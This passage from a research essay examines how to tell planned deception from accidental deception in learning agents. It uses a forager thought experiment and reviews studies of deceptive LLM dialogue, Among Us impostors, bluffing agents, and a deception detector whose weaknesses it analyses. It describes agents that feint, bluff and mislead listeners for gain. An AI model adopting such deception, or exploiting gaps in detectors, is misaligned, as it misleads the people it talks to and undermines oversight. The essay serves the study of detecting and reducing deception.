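Hunger, a learned habit or a plan can each lead to the same false belief, and an experimenter cannot tell which one did by counting false statements or wasted trips. The experimenter can learn more by changing one possible cause at a time and watching what happens to the behaviour.

### Changing one cause at a time

In the berry field, the easiest thing to change is the forager's hunger, which the experimenter can remove by setting its energy to full just before a trial. A forager that walked to the empty left patch only because it was hungry should now stay put, while one with a learned habit should go anyway. But staying put does not prove that the earlier walk was an accident. Food is worth less to a fed forager, so one that had been planning a feint may no longer find the trip worthwhile.

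The experimenter can also put up a screen so that the opponent cannot see the forager. Accidentally misleading behavior should continue behind the screen, because the opponent has no part in causing it. A planned feint should stop, but only if the forager can tell that it is hidden.

A learned habit may also persist behind the screen. If nothing the forager observed in training showed whether the opponent could see it, its policy cannot make the walk depend on that. But if the forager sometimes trained alone and could sense whether an opponent was present, reward will have strengthened the walk only when one was, and the forager will drop it when alone without having planned anything. Habit is therefore a possible explanation for either result, alongside hunger if the walk continues unseen and a plan if it stops.

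Replacing the opponent with a better-fitted one shows how much of the error comes from the opponent. Both opponents should watch recordings of the same walks, so that differences in their beliefs can't be due to changes in the forager's behavior. The false beliefs that disappear were due to poor fit, and the rest are due to something that can't be inferred from the walk, such as the forager's hunger.

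Another option is to guarantee the opponent's false belief in advance, for example by showing it a fake picture of berries on the left, and to let the forager see this. A forager that goes left to mislead the opponent then has no reason to make the trip, whereas a hungry one still needs food. This is close to the formal test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and shares its weakness. Ward and colleagues caution that their test assumes an agent that acts on a causal model of its environment and responds optimally when that environment changes, and it is unclear how far language models do this. An agent that still goes left may just have failed to understand that the opponent's false belief was guaranteed.

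Finally, the experimenter can retrain the forager without any gain from misleading, for instance by giving it the same amount of food on the right whether or not the opponent turns up. A habit that depended on the gain should fade. This test needs a comparison group that retrains equally long with the gain kept, because extra training may change behaviour by itself. The total amount of food should also stay the same, because making berries plentiful would remove the gain but also make the forager less hungry.

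The table shows what should happen to the walk in each case.

| Intervention | Hungry forager | Learned detour | Planned feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset hunger | Stops | Usually continues | Continues if the food is still worth the trip |
| Hide the forager | Continues | Continues, unless it depends on company | Stops if the forager can tell |
| Use a better-fitted opponent | Continues | Continues until retraining | Stops if the forager expects to fail |
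| Guarantee the false belief | Continues | Usually continues until retraining | Stops if the forager can tell |
| Retrain without the gain | Continues | Fades | Stops |

The tests work best in combination. Suppose a forager still walks left when fed, which makes hunger an unlikely explanation. If it ignores the guarantee and gives up the walk only after many unrewarded trips, the walk is probably a habit. If it drops the walk the first time it sees the guarantee, it more likely had a plan, provided it never met anything similar in training. If it had, it could have learned when to skip the walk the same way it learned to make it.

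### Hunger and poor fit in four cells

An experimenter has to vary both hunger and poor fit to separate their effects. The numbers in this example are invented. As in the hidden-hunger model, a fed forager walks to the food 90% of the time and a hungry one 50% of the time. The opponent counts as having a false belief if it assigns a probability above 0.7 to food being at an empty site.

One opponent has trained only on fed foragers. It always believes 0.9, so it has a false belief on 10% of fed days and 50% of hungry days.

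The other has trained broadly, with hungry foragers on a quarter of its days, and has learned that they tend to walk more slowly. It recognises 60% of hungry foragers and mistakes 10% of fed ones for hungry. Its belief is about 0.63 when it thinks the forager is hungry and 0.85 otherwise. On a hungry day, it therefore has a false belief only if it misses the hunger and the site is empty, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. On a fed day, it has a false belief 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time.

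| Opponent's training | Fed forager | Hungry forager | Effect of hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Broad | 9% | 20% | 11 points |
| Effect of narrow training | 1 point | 30 points | |

The main effect of hunger is its average effect across the two opponents, (40 + 11)/2 = 25.5 percentage points. The main effect of narrow training is (1 + 30)/2 = 15.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of hunger, 40 − 11 = 29 points.

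Because the interaction is large, the main effects are poor summaries. Narrow training does almost no harm while the forager is fed, so an experimenter who tested only fed foragers would conclude that narrowly and broadly trained opponents were equally good. Broad training removes 29 of the 40 points hunger adds, and the other 11 remain because the slower walk is an imperfect clue to hunger. If hunger left no visible trace, broad training could make the opponent less confident but could not help it tell hungry days from fed ones.

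The main effects also depend on how often each condition occurs. The 15.5-point figure is an average that counts fed and hungry days equally. If agents were hungry on only a quarter of days, narrow training would add 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 30 = 8.25 points.

With 200 independent trials per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 18 to 40 points. But 200 trials with one trained opponent are weak evidence about training in general, because that opponent may have been unusual. The experimenter would need to train several opponents of each kind. The forager should also stop learning during the test. Otherwise it might acquire different habits against different opponents, and the experimenter would no longer be comparing the same behaviour across cells.

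### Measuring false beliefs in conversation

In the berry field, the opponent's belief is a single probability. A listener in a conversation has many beliefs, and a speaker can improve some while damaging others. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment for such cases:

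M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here φ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are b₀ at the start and bₙ after the speaker's n messages. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. A positive score means the listener has moved away from the truth.

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. After two messages from the seller, the buyer believes in the garden with probability 0.9 and in the garage with probability 0.8. The total error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so M is −0.05, even though the buyer is badly wrong about the garage. It therefore helps to look at each belief separately as well as at the total.

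Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs in four kinds of conversation, including house sales and appeals for charity. They asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of falsehoods. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved in any direction correlated at 0.738, and 60 dialogues may be too few to show that belief misalignment is the better measure of the two.

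The measure detects harm to the listener's beliefs, whatever the speaker intended. If a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, the buyer may wrongly infer that it also has many bedrooms. A lie can also bring a buyer closer to the truth. If a seller falsely claims that a small house with many bedrooms is big, the buyer may correctly expect more bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues give both examples but excluded such connections between facts from their experiments.

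They also warn that the score may overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker or overreacts to a minor cue, and understate it when the listener is stubborn. These errors make it harder to judge the speaker, but they are useful for studying accidental deception, because an experimenter could give the same messages to two listeners and attribute any difference in the score to the listeners. To learn about intent, the experimenter would still have to intervene on the speaker.

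Measuring beliefs is also a safer test of deception than looking at who wins. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had language models play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, without being voted out. Mirakhor recorded the crewmates' suspicions before and after each discussion. When 21 models played against copies of themselves, discussion made crewmates more suspicious of the impostors on average for every model, yet impostors still won many games by killing efficiently and surviving. Mirakhor concludes that they won without successfully deceiving anyone. That doesn't follow from an average, because some discussions may have fooled the crewmates while others gave the impostor away.

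### A detector for behaviour that does not fit

An ordinary opponent cannot reset another agent's hunger, so it has to judge from what it sees. The detector in *ℵ-IPOMDP* lets an agent notice when another's behaviour fits none of its models, even if it cannot work out what the other is doing. Alon and colleagues designed it for agents whose opponents reason more deeply than they do.

Their main test was the 12-round bargaining game in which a cunning sender pretends to make random offers, so that the receiver gives up on bargaining. For each kind of sender it can model, the receiver simulates 200 possible histories and makes two checks:

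- It compresses each simulated series of offers, and the real one, with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more, so a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same low offer stands out.
- It compares its total earnings with its earnings in the simulations.

If either result is too far from the middle of the simulated range, the receiver rules out that kind of sender for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every kind, it refuses all further offers, which leaves both players with nothing.

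This threat works because a sophisticated sender can predict it. These senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make some better ones. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A fairer ratio did not always earn the receiver more. When the sender aimed to keep at least half the money, the receiver usually earned less than the tenth it would have got by letting the sender exploit it, because the bargaining broke down. The receiver earned twice that tenth under the best settings when the sender would accept less than half.

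Alon and colleagues also tested the detector in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it protected a bluffing player from an opponent that saw through the bluff. When the opponent's moves stopped making sense, the bluffer switched to the move with the best worst case, and neither player then gained from the other. The players did not learn their earnings until the end, so only the check on behaviour could trigger the detector.

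The detector often flags senders that are not deceptive. The setting that reduced the earnings ratio by 40% accepts only total earnings between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulations. A random sender will fall outside that range about 60% of the time at any one check, and the detector rejects it after a single failure. In the simulations, the chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender was below one half at the loosest settings and close to 1 at strict ones. Even loose settings reduced the receiver's average share with a random sender from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4. An unexpectedly generous sender can also trigger the detector.

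A hungry agent could be mistaken for a deceiver for the same reason. *ℵ-IPOMDP* assumes that behaviour fails to fit the opponent's model only because the other agent reasons at a different depth. If the model leaves out a forager's hunger, the forager's behaviour would also fail to fit, and the opponent would treat it as a deceiver. If hunger and deception set off the alarm equally often, the alarm provides no evidence about which caused it.

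Alon and colleagues recognise that the detector may overreact to an innocent mistake or an error in the agent's own model. They suggest replacing its yes-or-no output with a degree of confidence. A milder response would also help. For example, an opponent in the berry field could stop relying on the forager's walk without punishing the forager.

### Making hunger visible

As the hidden-hunger model showed, an opponent that can see hunger makes smaller errors, because it can discount a hungry forager's walk.

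Recent simulations of language-model agents offer only indirect evidence. Agents could see each other's energy in *The Energy Society* but not in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, and neither study measured whether agents misled one another. Rerunning the second simulation with visible power levels would be a direct test if someone also recorded what agents believed about one another.

The simulation should generate the display, because an agent that controls its own display can learn to exaggerate its need, like the healthy signallers in the Sidney game. Even an accurate display could help a rival choose a weakened target.

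### Training with varied partners

The best evidence for training with varied partners comes from cooperative games, where nobody has a reason to deceive. Mirakhor also trained agents to play Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on hints. Some players play a card as soon as they get a positive hint about it, while others wait for more evidence, so an honest hint can mislead a partner who follows a different convention. Expert agents scored 23.0 out of 25 with copies of themselves but 1.8 with experts from separate training runs.

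To deal with this, Mirakhor sorted recorded games by convention, trained a specialist in each, and trained a new agent against all the specialists. With this training alone, the new agent, which started from expert games, scored only 3.2 with agents trained by other methods. After much more practice, including simulated continuations of games with different specialists, it scored 13.5.

Two standard training methods scored 7.2 and 7.7 on the same test. An earlier method that also encourages variety scored 12.2. Each score has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points, so the new method may not be better than the earlier one. The new agent still did much worse with strangers than with copies of itself, with which it scored 24.2.

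Mirakhor measured Hanabi scores, not how often hints created false beliefs, so the results support the remedy only indirectly. Training partners also have to differ in whatever the observer might misread. An observer trained with a hundred different foragers would still misread hunger if all of them had been well fed.

### Keeping uncertainty calibrated

When a calibrated opponent is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. In Mirakhor's Among Us games between different models, the crewmates' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.005 to 0.018 on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a player that always stated the same well-chosen probability would be off by only about 0.022.

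Comparing familiar and unfamiliar opponents is more informative about fit. Crewmates' average squared error was 0.190 when the impostor's model came from the same family as theirs and 0.192 when it did not, so this kind of unfamiliarity barely affected them. But because Mirakhor measured calibration without trying to improve it, the experiment cannot show whether better calibration would prevent false beliefs.

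An opponent can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about hungry agents. In the hidden-hunger model, even the opponent that trained on the true mixture of days is overconfident whenever the forager is hungry. An experimenter should check calibration separately for fed and hungry agents, even though the opponent cannot tell them apart.

### Removing the payoff

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried two ways of stopping an agent from learning to deceive for gain. One cuts the agent's influence on the other player during training. In the war game with the weak defender, the agent then learned an honest policy, because a bluff could no longer keep the attacker away.

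Cutting the adviser's influence failed in a game where the adviser sees a number and reports one to a player who bets on it. The adviser usually earns most when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Without influence, it earned the same whatever it reported, so it did not learn to report honestly or to deceive.

The other method, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. It accepts a more rewarding policy only after checking that the new policy does not deceive in any possible situation. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every situation may be impractical in larger games.

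Neither method would do much to reduce accidental deception. The shield's definition of deception requires intent, so the shield would allow a forager that misleads only because it is hungry. Cutting the forager's influence on its opponent would not change how it searches for food, since it never searched to get a response from the opponent.

Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained a small Llama model, playing a house seller, to keep the listener's beliefs accurate by rewarding it for low belief misalignment. Its misalignment was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. They report no significant sacrifice in performance, but the seller's average task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the task reward at 0.52. Telling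 a larger Llama model to be honest did not help, as its misalignment was 0.75 with the instruction and 0.67 without it.

This training penalises false beliefs whatever their cause, so it could reduce accidental as well as deliberate deception. But the researchers evaluated the seller with the same measure they had used to train it, and with a trusting buyer. A seller that has learned what one kind of buyer misunderstands may still mislead another kind.
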